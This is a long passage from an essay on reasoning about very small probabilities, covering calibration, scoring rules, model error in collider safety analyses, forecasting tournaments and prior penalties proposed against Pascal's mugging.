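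A set of forecasts can be well calibrated even when many of the individual forecasts are badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a million claims a probability of one in a million. In fact, a thousand of the claims each have a one in 1,000 chance of being true, and the rest are impossible. About one claim will come true, as he predicted, but he has underestimated the probability of each of those thousand claims by a factor of a thousand.

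Very small probabilities can't be checked even in this imperfect way. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. When p is 3/n, this is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5 per cent. So if n trials pass without the event, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Supporting a probability of one in a billion therefore takes about three billion trials without the event, and supporting Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion takes about 30 quadrillion. A person who judged one claim every second for eighty years would judge only about 2.5 billion.

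Overconfidence is much easier to expose. If someone gives a thousand independent claims a probability of one in a billion each, and one of them turns out to be true, either he misjudged the claims or a one-in-a-million event happened.

The largest studies of calibration do not come close to testing very small probabilities. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint, examines about a million resolved contracts from four prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. The share of events that occurred roughly matched the price, in twelve subject areas and over periods from hours to years. But even if all million contracts had been priced at one in a billion and no event had occurred, the data would have shown only that the rate was below about 3 in a million.

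### Scoring a forecast of one in a billion

Forecasting tournaments use scoring rules, which grade each forecast against what happened. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is n bits if the forecaster gave a probability of 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> to what happened. Under both rules, lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he believes.

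| Forecast | Brier, event does not occur | Brier, event occurs | Logarithmic, event does not occur | Logarithmic, event occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.999998 | 0.0000014 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>−18</sup> | 0.999999998 | 0.0000000014 bits | 29.9 bits |

If the event does not occur, the two Brier scores differ by about a trillionth. Changing the forecast for a coin toss from 50 to 51 per cent changes the score ten billion times as much. Even if the event occurs, the scores differ by only two millionths, because both forecasters were almost as wrong as they could be.

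The logarithmic score does separate them in that case, since the forecaster who said one in a billion scores ten bits worse. Its penalty also has no upper limit. A forecaster who gave the event one chance in a googolplex would be penalized more than three googol bits, and one who gave it zero would get an infinite penalty. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, suggest logarithmic scoring for studies of catastrophic risk because it heavily penalizes forecasters for missing very unlikely events.

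The logarithmic score still penalizes a forecaster for giving too low a probability only when the event occurs. Suppose the right probability is one in a million and a forecaster always says one in a billion. His expected loss from the error is only 8.5 millionths of a bit per question, and it comes entirely from the roughly one question in a million where the event occurs. On every other question he scores slightly better than someone who gives the right probability. So if no such event occurs during a tournament, the forecaster who gives the lowest probabilities scores best.

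But the difference can matter a great deal to a decision. If eight billion lives are at stake, a probability of one in a billion means 8 expected deaths, and one in a million means 8,000.

### Lottery tickets and wizards

Some tiny probabilities are easy to justify. A lottery that draws six balls from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations, so anyone can confidently give each a probability of one in 13,983,816. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) repeat Yudkowsky's remark that if we couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million, we couldn't run lotteries.

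The justification is that exactly one combination will come up, and nothing favours any of them. Someone who gives every combination the same probability makes nearly 14 million forecasts about a single draw, and exactly one comes true, so his forecasts must be calibrated. He can also check whether the machine is fair. Each ball should appear in 6 draws out of 49 on average, and a few thousand draws would reveal one that comes up much too often. The same reasoning applies to the sequence of twenty coin tosses in *Pascal's Muggle*. Its probability of about one in a million is twenty halves multiplied together, and anyone can test whether a coin lands heads half the time.

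We have no comparable set of equal possibilities for the mugger, such as 10 quadrillion muggers of whom exactly one is a wizard. The closest relevant sample is everyone who has ever lived, which *Pascal's Muggle* puts at roughly a hundred billion people. Even if we knew that none of them had magic powers, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of wizards would be 3 in 100 billion. At that probability, an offer of 10<sup>18</sup> happy days has an expected value of 30 million happy days. The true share may be far lower, but we couldn't establish that from this sample.

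Pascal needs an argument to get below that bound, and his probability is then only as reliable as that argument. He might say, for example, that magic would break physical laws that have held in every experiment, or that the mugger's home dimension would take a great many bits to describe.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues consider a scientific report which concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Strictly, this is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

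P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The report's figure of 10<sup>−9</sup> is P(X|A). Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also only one in 1,000. The first term is then just under 10<sup>−9</sup> and the second is 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−6</sup>, so the total is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

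One chance in 1,000 of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on retracted biomedical papers, that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

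An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his physics did not include radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the theory but left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

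In general, a flaw could mean that the report's estimate is too high or too low. But when an argument gives a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, almost any figure that might replace it is larger, so allowing for error nearly always raises the overall probability. By the same reasoning, allowing for error lowers probabilities very close to 1. It hardly matters for moderate probabilities, since a small chance of error might change 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent.

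#### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to two machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. One fear about RHIC was that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. An influential 1999 safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the history of the universe, and the stars have survived.

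This analysis took about 30 steps. If each had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported. The analysis did have a gap. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that the survival of the Earth is weaker evidence than it seems, because observers in a universe where planets regularly blew up would also find that their own planet had survived. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower bound, below one in a trillion per year. By then RHIC had been running for five years based on the original argument.

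For the LHC, the main worry was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Its 2008 safety analysis gave no probability, but it made three arguments for safety. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones without doing harm. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

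Ord and colleagues then ask how reliable these arguments would have to be. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, keeping the expected number of deaths below 1,000 requires P(X|not A) × P(not A) to be below about 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. If there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case is unsound, the chance of disaster given that it is unsound must be below 0.15 per cent. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without further argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the final word.

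Their numbers are only illustrations, and the answer changes if the three lines of defence are independent. If each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million, and P(X|not A) could be as high as 15 per cent. Perfect independence is unlikely, though, when the same people assess all three. The LHC has since run for years without incident, but Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies here too, because nobody would have been left to observe a catastrophe.

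*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 analysis, spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Such a figure could be correct if the physics behind it applies. But to use it as the probability of disaster, one would have to be at least that sure that the physics does apply. If there were even a one in a million chance of a flaw, and a one in a million chance of disaster given a flaw, the probability of disaster from that source would be 10<sup>−12</sup>, which is 10<sup>28</sup> times larger than 10<sup>−40</sup>.

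### Why doubt cannot raise everything

The weak point of this reasoning is P(X|not A), the probability of the event if the argument against it fails. A flaw in a proof that something is safe removes a reason for confidence but doesn't make the thing dangerous. The probability of harm is then whatever it would have been without the proof.

That probability can't be one in 1,000 for every hypothesis, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot sum to more than 1. If a billion hypotheses, only one of which can be true, each have a probability of one in a billion, and self-doubt raised each probability to one in a million, they would sum to 1,000. A one in 1,000 chance that the whole analysis is wrong provides only 0.001 of probability to share among the hypotheses, so the average hypothesis gains at most a trillionth. In the lottery, the possibility that somebody has rigged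 the draw raises the chances of the cheat's ticket and lowers those of the rest, but a player who doesn't know which ticket is the cheat's should not change his estimate of his own odds.

Doubt about an argument can therefore make a hypothesis much more probable only if that hypothesis accounts for a substantial share of the ways the argument could be wrong. The collider hypothesis plausibly does, because it covers every way the machine could destroy the Earth, and physicists had described several, which the safety report was meant to rule out. By contrast, Ord and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses balance.

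At stakes of this size, the two probabilities need to balance only roughly, because a difference of less than 10<sup>−10</sup> between them amounts to less than one expected death. The mugger's googolplex would require a much closer balance.

#### What this means for the mugger

Let X now be the proposition that the mugger will deliver his 10<sup>18</sup> happy days, and A the proposition that Pascal's reasons for disbelieving in magic are sound. Suppose Pascal copies the figures from the scientific report, with one chance in 1,000 that his reasons are flawed and, if they are, one in 1,000 that the mugger delivers. The probability of X then rises from 10<sup>−16</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup>. This raises the offer's expected value from 100 happy days to a trillion, so allowing for error in his own reasoning makes Pascal much more likely to accept it.

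But the second figure is far too high. Even if Pascal is wrong about magic, he has no idea who has it or what they do with it. Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that by the mugger's logic the victim needn't wait for a mugger, since any silent stranger in a stadium might also reward him lavishly for his wallet. If one of 50,000 spectators is a wizard, each has on average a one in 50,000 chance of being the wizard. The wizard must also want wallets, keep promises and reward people with happy days. For the offer to be worth less than the wallet, P(X|not A) has to be below 10<sup>−15</sup>, which is about the chance of guessing 50 yes-or-no details correctly. That many seems possible, although the mugger's testimony may settle a few of them.

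This defence fails if the mugger promises a googolplex of days, because his story has far too few details. It also has too few rival stories, because at most 2<sup>n</sup> different stories can be told in n bits. So requiring probabilities to sum to 1 protects Pascal only about as much as a complexity prior does.

The probabilities of receiving exactly 1 day, exactly 2 days, exactly 3 days and so on cannot sum to more than 1, so very few numbers around a googolplex can have a probability much above one in a googolplex. The mugger's number could still be one of these exceptions, because it can be written briefly, while nearly all numbers of that size take about a googol digits to write down.

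Model error also makes it hard to refute the mugger by argument alone. Anyone who argues that the probability is one in a googolplex has to allow for a flaw in the argument, and the chance of a flaw in any human argument is higher than that. The figure is tenable only if the probability would be about as low without the argument, for instance because the prior already included a leverage penalty.

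Ord and colleagues accept that their argument applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and the scientific report's 10<sup>−9</sup> should be taken at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is 10<sup>−6</sup>. The overall probability is then about 10<sup>−7</sup>, a hundred times the report's figure.

### How well people judge rare events

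People generally overestimate small proportions. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) reproduces data from a YouGov survey that asked Americans how common various groups are. About 1 per cent of the population is Muslim, but the average estimate was 27 per cent and the median 20 per cent. For transgender people, also about 1 per cent, the average was 21 per cent and the median 12 per cent. However, the direction of the error depends on how people learn that something is rare. Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn about a rare event by watching repeated trials choose as though it were less probable than it is.

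The form of the question can matter even more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, the institute gave respondents from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. With eight billion lives at stake, the first answer implies 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. Anyone calculating an expected value from the public's probability would therefore first have to choose how to ask for it.

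The examples may have pulled the answers down, and the "1 in X" wording may have too. *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices* (Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, 2023) notes earlier research which found that people judge a risk to be greater when they read "1 in 200" than when they read "5 in 1000". Someone trying to match a vague feeling of unlikelihood might therefore choose a larger X. In the discussion below *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, guessed that the format would affect experts and practised forecasters less, because most of the experts already had settled views and the forecasters were more used to thinking in probabilities.

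Practised forecasters do well on ordinary questions. Tetlock helped to develop the study of superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. In contests sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, his team's average Brier scores (lower is better) on more than 400 questions over four years were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of the control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts. But the organisers chose questions to which experts gave a probability between 10 and 90 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested whether the same methods work on extreme risks. They expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but don't know how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that tournaments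 suit such risks badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to study those risks anyway. According to an account by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October 2022. The superforecasters put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the experts put it at 6 per cent. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers.

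The clearest failures concerned artificial intelligence. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent probability to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. An AI system did so in July 2025. On three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the results that occurred probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent, while experts gave them 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. If the four questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times more probable on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters' (a difference of six bits). The real difference is smaller, because faster progress in AI would affect all four. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

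Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about improbable events, none of which happened. The rule would score equally well whether those events had a chance of one in 50 or one in 50 million. Accuracy on the resolved questions also could not be used to identify whose views about extinction to trust, because its correlations with participants' long-term risk estimates were all close to zero.

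These results concern probabilities of a few per cent, where three dozen questions can reveal something about calibration. They suggest that a forecaster's estimate of 2 per cent deserves some suspicion, but they provide no way to tell a good estimate of one in a billion from a bad one.

### Imprecise and undefined probabilities

If evidence can't distinguish one in a billion from one in a trillion, it may be a mistake to state either. Hájek and Jackson ask how probable it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Hardly anyone could defend an answer of 0.6432, and many people couldn't even say whether the probability is more or less than 0.5. One response is to represent such a belief with a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

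The expected value then becomes a range too. Suppose Pascal's probability of receiving the mugger's 10<sup>18</sup> days runs from 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−12</sup>. The wallet is worth one day to him, so the expected gain from paying runs from −0.99 days to just under a million. Paying is better at some probabilities in the range and refusing is better at others, so maximising expected value no longer gives an answer. He would need a further rule, such as acting on the lowest probability in the range or on some average.

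This doesn't stop a mugger who can raise his offer. If he offers 10<sup>21</sup> days, even the lowest probability gives an expected gain of 9 days, so paying has a positive expected value across the whole range. Any range with a lower limit above zero has the same weakness.

A range that extends to zero avoids the problem. Hájek has argued that Pascal's original wager fails if someone may rationally hold such a range for the existence of God, because even an infinite reward adds nothing when its probability is zero. Many philosophers object that it is irrational to give zero probability to something possible, and that including zero in the range is no better. Hájek and Jackson mention that the range could instead begin at an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. This would work well against a mugger whose promises are finite, because an infinitesimal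 chance of any finite number of days is worth less than the wallet. However, it works by making the lower limit so small that no ordinary evidence could ever raise it to an appreciable probability.

A more radical view is that some hypotheses have no probability at all. Pascal wrote that reason can decide nothing about God's existence, and Hájek and Jackson discuss the suggestion that someone without evidence either way should leave the probability undefined. An expected value with an undefined term is itself undefined, so the argument for the wager would fail, as would the argument for accepting the mugger's offer.

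Refusing to assign a probability to one such claim leaves other actions without expected values too. If "this man is a wizard who rewards payment" has no probability, "this man is a wizard who rewards refusal" presumably has none either, so refusing has no expected value. Neither does taking the bus, since some wizard might reward that too. A reasoner who leaves these terms out of the sum so that he can still compare buses with trains is in practice treating them as zero.

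*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a similar complaint about risk assessment, that some dangers have no objective probabilities. It grants that experts' figures are often rough and disputed, but argues that there is no alternative to using them when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. Tetlock and colleagues make a similar argument in reply to people who would take precautions against catastrophe without estimating its probability. Because anyone can invent a disastrous consequence of any technology, those people must still decide how improbable a story has to be before they ignore it.

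## Changing the prior: penalties for computing cost and for influence

If the mugger's promise of a googolplex of lives should have a probability anywhere near one in a googolplex, the prior has to start that low, because no observation or argument will bring it down that far. A complexity prior doesn't start that low, because it depends on a program's length in bits and not on how much computation the program does when it runs.

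### Charging for computing time

The obvious repair is to penalise hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory, and Yudkowsky considered it in *Pascal's Mugging*. The simplest formula divides a program's usual weight by its running time:

weight = 2<sup>−L</sup> / T,

where L is the program's length in bits and T is the number of steps it takes to produce the outcome in question. (A constant factor turns these weights into probabilities. It is the same for every hypothesis, so it makes no difference here.)

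Simulating a life takes at least one step, so T is at least N for a program that simulates N lives. The hypothesis therefore contributes at most N × 2<sup>−L</sup>/N = 2<sup>−L</sup> lives to the expected value of paying. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits, his offer is worth less than 10<sup>−30</sup> of a life, whether he promises a googolplex of lives or 3↑↑↑↑3. In the standard coding, the values of 2<sup>−L</sup> for all programs add up to at most 1, so the sum of the contributions from all hypotheses converges too.

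A harsher formula supposes that every step of a computation has a small chance, 1/R, of halting it. The weight is then 2<sup>−L</sup> × (1 − 1/R)<sup>T</sup>, which falls exponentially once T is much larger than R. If the victim reasons this way, the mugger does best to promise about R lives, because any larger promise is worth less. This version is attractive because R could come from evidence, such as how long the universe has already run without failing. But a reasoner who is unsure of R has to average over its possible values. If he gives each value a probability according to its complexity, then R = 3↑↑↑↑3 is hardly less probable than many far smaller values, and the mugger's argument works again.

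Whether a penalty on memory stops the mugger depends on how steep it is. A mugger who simulates N victims one after another can reuse the same memory, and needs only about log<sub>2</sub> N extra bits to count them, so dividing the prior weight by the number of bits would barely affect him. Halving the weight for every bit would stop him. A program with S bits of memory has only about 2<sup>S</sup> possible states and loops forever once it returns to an earlier one, so it can simulate at most about 2<sup>S</sup> victims before it starts repeating itself.

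Yudkowsky called this kind of penalty a hack that solves the problem, and then asked whether explanations really are less likely when they take more computation. If so, he should think that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory than galaxies do. Suppose the program for the backdrop is 100 bits longer than the program for real galaxies, because it has to specify where all the lights go, but runs 10<sup>40</sup> times faster. The extra bits divide its weight by about 10<sup>30</sup> and the shorter running time multiplies it by 10<sup>40</sup>, so the backdrop is nearly 8 billion times more probable. Looking through a telescope wouldn't change these odds, because both programs produce the same view.

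The penalty is even larger for quantum physics. With general methods on an ordinary computer, the computation needed to simulate it exactly roughly doubles with each additional particle, so under the first formula each particle lowers the prior by about one bit. A universe of 10<sup>80</sup> atoms would start some 10<sup>80</sup> bits behind Yudkowsky's other example, a coarse simulation of a single human mind, and nobody could ever collect enough evidence to make up the difference.

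The problem with a resource penalty is that it makes a large universe improbable whether or not anything in it depends on us. It counts against the existence of distant galaxies, for example, even though they have nothing to do with a mugger's request for five dollars.

### Hanson's argument

One could apply the penalty only to large threats and not to galaxies. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post reported that he would worry roughly ten times less about a threat to kill 1,000 people than about a threat to kill one, and would ignore a threat to kill a million. He suggested extrapolating from there. This is quite sensible as a description of how people respond to extortion. But Yudkowsky pointed out that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They could hardly have skipped the calculation on the ground that so many deaths must be improbable,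 because the badness of an event can't alone make it unlikely.

In a comment on the same post, the economist Robin Hanson proposed instead that enormous disasters have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky at first thought this was another arbitrary penalty on large numbers of victims. He changed his mind when another commenter, Michael Vassar, remarked that Hanson's claim was fairly easy to prove. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's existence, so nearly all of them must be people whose existence someone else controls.

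*Pascal's Muggle* turns this into a numerical bound. It counts a person as solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes behind it runs through the decisions of at most ten people, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event. It defines someone's fate as a matter so important that at most ten decisions of that size could settle, to within 50 per cent, how well things turn out for him. His fate can therefore be decided on at most ten occasions, with at most ten people solely responsible each time, which gives at most 100 pairings between him and someone responsible for his fate.

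A population of M people contains at most 100 × M such pairings. Anyone who is solely responsible for the fates of X people accounts for X of these pairings, so at most 100 × M/X people can have that responsibility. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being one of them, however large the population is. The limits of ten are arbitrary, and other fixed limits would only replace 100 with another constant.

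Under this leverage penalty, a hypothesis on which you decide the fate of a googolplex of people starts with a probability of at most 100 in a googolplex, before accounting for its complexity. The penalty applies only to your place in the world, so a universe with a googolplex of inhabitants keeps whatever probability its complexity gives it. Similarly, it is improbable that you hold the winning ticket in a lottery with 14 million tickets, but not that such a lottery exists. The penalty doesn't make the existence of real galaxies less probable, as long as nobody here controls what happens to a vast population in them.

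The argument concerns people, and in the 2007 discussion a commenter replaced the victims with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs in a factory farm outside our universe. The pigs don't decide whether to pay the mugger, so if the random draw is only among beings who make such decisions, the number of pigs has no effect on the chance of being the one who decides. *Pascal's Muggle* has a version that can include the pigs because it counts causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects. A randomly selected node has at most a 100/3↑↑↑3 chance of being in a unique position with respect to 3↑↑↑3 others. The proof requires the network to be finite. Yudkowsky suggests that the problem with infinite networks may lie in infinity itself.

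### Locating yourself among the observers

The leverage penalty looks much less like an extra rule if you read it as the result of having to specify which observer you are. A program that generates a universe doesn't by itself predict what you will see, because the universe may contain many observers. Picking out one of N equally likely observers takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits, and if each bit halves the probability, the probability is multiplied by 1/N. The mugger's story looked short because it left out the roughly 3.3 googol bits needed to pick out one of a googolplex of observers.

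Wei Dai, another commenter on the 2007 post, arrived at a similar formula but applied it to value instead of probability. He measured a person's complexity as the number of bits needed to describe the universe plus the number needed to locate the person within it, and halved the weight of that person's welfare for each bit. The weights of everyone in a universe can't add up to more than the universe's prior probability, so 3↑↑↑↑3 victims together count for no more than 2<sup>−L</sup>. He compared this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which people commonly give less weight to their future selves on less probable branches.

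Yudkowsky asked whether the value of his existence would then shrink as the universe expanded and he became harder to find in it. He also asked whether he could raise his value by putting into orbit a huge, unmistakable arrow pointing at himself. Dai answered that his value would shrink as the universe expanded, but that everyone else's would shrink by the same factor, so this would not affect any choice. He admitted that the arrow was a more serious problem, although it would raise the value of everyone nearby almost as much.

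The arrow is also a problem for reading Hanson's penalty as an address. If the penalty depends on the length of the shortest description that picks a person out, it is small for people in conspicuous positions, and "the one person on whom all the others depend" is an extremely conspicuous position. That phrase takes far fewer than 3.3 googol bits. Dai's scheme avoids this problem because his discount applies to the victims, and a googolplex of victims can't all be conspicuous. Hanson's penalty applies to the person who decides, so it works only if every observer in a universe starts with an equal share of the probability, whatever their position.

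Another objection in the thread was that the mugger can promise to make his victims aware that they are victims. You have no such awareness, so if he is telling the truth, you must be the one who decides, and no improbability seems to be left. Yudkowsky had already answered that if somebody has such power and uses it, nearly all minds are victims. If the mugger's story is true, the chance that you are not a victim is therefore one in N, whereas in an ordinary world you would expect not to be one. By Bayes' rule, finding yourself outside the simulation counts against his story by a factor of about N.

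This answer assumes that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in a given world. The same commenter noted that this commits you to physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument. If N humans will ever live, a random one has only a 100 billion in N chance of being among the first 100 billion, so being born this early is evidence that N is not very large. Some philosophers avoid this result with the self-indication assumption, which makes a hypothesis more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains. But that would multiply the probability of the mugger's world by N and exactly cancel the leverage penalty. (Bostrom, who joined the discussion, rejected the assumption.) The counting argument shows, uncontroversially, that few people have great influence, but turning that into a prior for the victim in the alley requires a disputed rule about observers.

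### Why the prior needs both penalties

On its own, a leverage penalty can still leave the mugger's offers worth accepting. In one dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle*, the victim gives a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3 to the claim that five dollars will save 3↑↑↑3 people. The mugger points out that this is an expected one life saved for five dollars, which is a good bargain. The victim asks whether he would save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny, and the mugger agrees. Because the victim considers this smaller promise 500 times more probable, the expected value is still one life, and he pays the penny.

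The same defect appears in the hypotheses whose payoffs, counted here in lives that depend on your act, are towers of n twos. The leverage penalty alone gives each hypothesis a probability of 1 divided by its payoff. Both penalties together give it a probability of 2<sup>−n</sup> divided by its payoff.

| n | Payoff | Probability, leverage penalty only | Product | Probability, both penalties | Product |
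|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 16 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/128 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1/65,536 | 1 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 2<sup>65,536</sup> | 2<sup>−65,536</sup> | 1 | 2<sup>−65,541</sup> | 1/32 |

With the leverage penalty alone, every product is 1, so the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. With both penalties, the products are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the sum is exactly 1. If the bound is 100/X instead of 1/X, the sum is at most 100. This holds however large the payoffs are, because the leverage penalty cancels them and leaves only the complexity penalty.

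If the payoffs grow slowly enough, the leverage penalty alone doesn't give a valid prior, because the probabilities it assigns have an infinite sum. Yudkowsky considers a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives, a probability of 1/(3↑↑↑3 + 1) of saving 3↑↑↑3 + 1 lives, and so on. These probabilities are the tail of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which diverges. The expected value is also infinite, since each possibility adds one expected life.

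### How the combined prior escapes the theorem

De Blanc's 2007 theorem requires a computable positive lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis, and the combined prior has none. He doesn't discuss such a prior, but a lemma in his proof is enough to show this.

The lemma states that B(j), the largest number that any program numbered from 0 to j outputs, exceeds every computable function infinitely often. We can turn the program that outputs B(j) into a hypothesis on which B(j) people live happily if you take the bus and nothing unusual happens if you walk. On this hypothesis you are responsible for the fates of B(j) people, so its prior probability is at most 1/B(j), ignoring the factor of 100.

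Now suppose that a computable lower bound existed. For any j, you could translate programs 0 to j into hypotheses of this kind, calculate the bound for each, and call the smallest result 1/q(j). The record holder is one of these hypotheses, so 1/q(j) is at most its probability, which is at most 1/B(j). Therefore q(j) is at least B(j) for every j. But q is computable, so this contradicts the lemma, and no such bound exists.

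De Blanc's 2009 theorem about agents that keep acting has the same condition, so it does not apply to the combined prior either. Unlike the remedies he lists in that paper, the combined prior both keeps every hypothesis and leaves the utility function unchanged.

Escaping a theorem about divergence leaves convergence still to be proved. The cancellation in the table proves it, but only for the difference in expected value between two acts. A world of N happy people who don't depend on you keeps its full complexity prior, so the expected value of everything that exists is still infinite. Such worlds add the same amount to taking the bus as to walking, so they drop out if the reasoner compares the two acts within each hypothesis before summing over hypotheses. An agent that first calculates each policy's total expected utility and then compares the totals, as de Blanc's does, would still be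 comparing infinity with infinity.

### A hundred billion humans and 10<sup>80</sup> centuries

A prior that makes great influence improbable should not rule out influence that people really have. *Pascal's Muggle* applies the penalty to our own universe, taken at face value. There seem to be no aliens, and the galaxies that our descendants could reach contain about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Yudkowsky supposes that these atoms could one day support the equivalent of 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, a number he admits copying from the number of atoms because the exact figure doesn't matter. About 10<sup>11</sup> humans have ever lived, for at most a century or so each, and whether all that later life comes about depends on them.

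The calculation is the same as the earlier one, except that 10<sup>11</sup> people share responsibility instead of ten. The prior probability of being in this position is about 10<sup>11</sup> × 10/10<sup>80</sup> = 10<sup>−68</sup>, and overcoming those odds takes about 226 bits of evidence.

Any written record of 226 coin tosses is as improbable as this much evidence requires, and Yudkowsky notes that the eyes send the brain about a megabit of data per second. But data are evidence for a hypothesis only to the extent that they are more probable if it is true, so the strength of the evidence depends on how rare the experience is. If things are as they appear, only 10<sup>11</sup> of the 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life will belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on the original Earth. Looking around the room therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 10<sup>69</sup>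 in favour of being one of them, which is enough.

A larger future makes our position more improbable in advance, but it also makes our experiences rarer by the same factor, provided nobody else has them, and rarer experiences are stronger evidence that we hold that position. Yudkowsky's general rule is that a coherent picture of the universe must make your experiences at least as rare as your influence is great. Someone who believes he can affect 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life has to believe that almost nobody in those centuries has experiences like his.

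That proviso could fail. Suppose that for every real person looking around a room on Earth, later civilisations run 10<sup>20</sup> simulations of their ancestors with the same experience. You would then have about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of being the real one, and your expected influence would fall from a share in 10<sup>80</sup> centuries to a share in 10<sup>60</sup>, which is still enormous. The penalty itself gives no reason to believe in the simulations, since ordinary experience is strong enough evidence to overcome it without them.

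Distinctions beyond being human add little to the penalty. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is one of perhaps 10<sup>4</sup> people to make a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies. Being one of 10<sup>4</sup> out of 10<sup>11</sup> humans multiplies the penalty by 10<sup>7</sup>, which adds about 23 bits to the 226 bits for being human. An argument that such a person can't be so special would count much more strongly against the belief that they live on Earth.

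None of this works for a mugger who offers 3↑↑↑3 lives. In a population of that size, chance alone would make vast numbers of people hallucinate any given experience, so no experience could be rare enough to single out the one who decides. The main objection to the penalty is that this may make it impossible to overcome, even with good evidence.

### A reality that would match the prior

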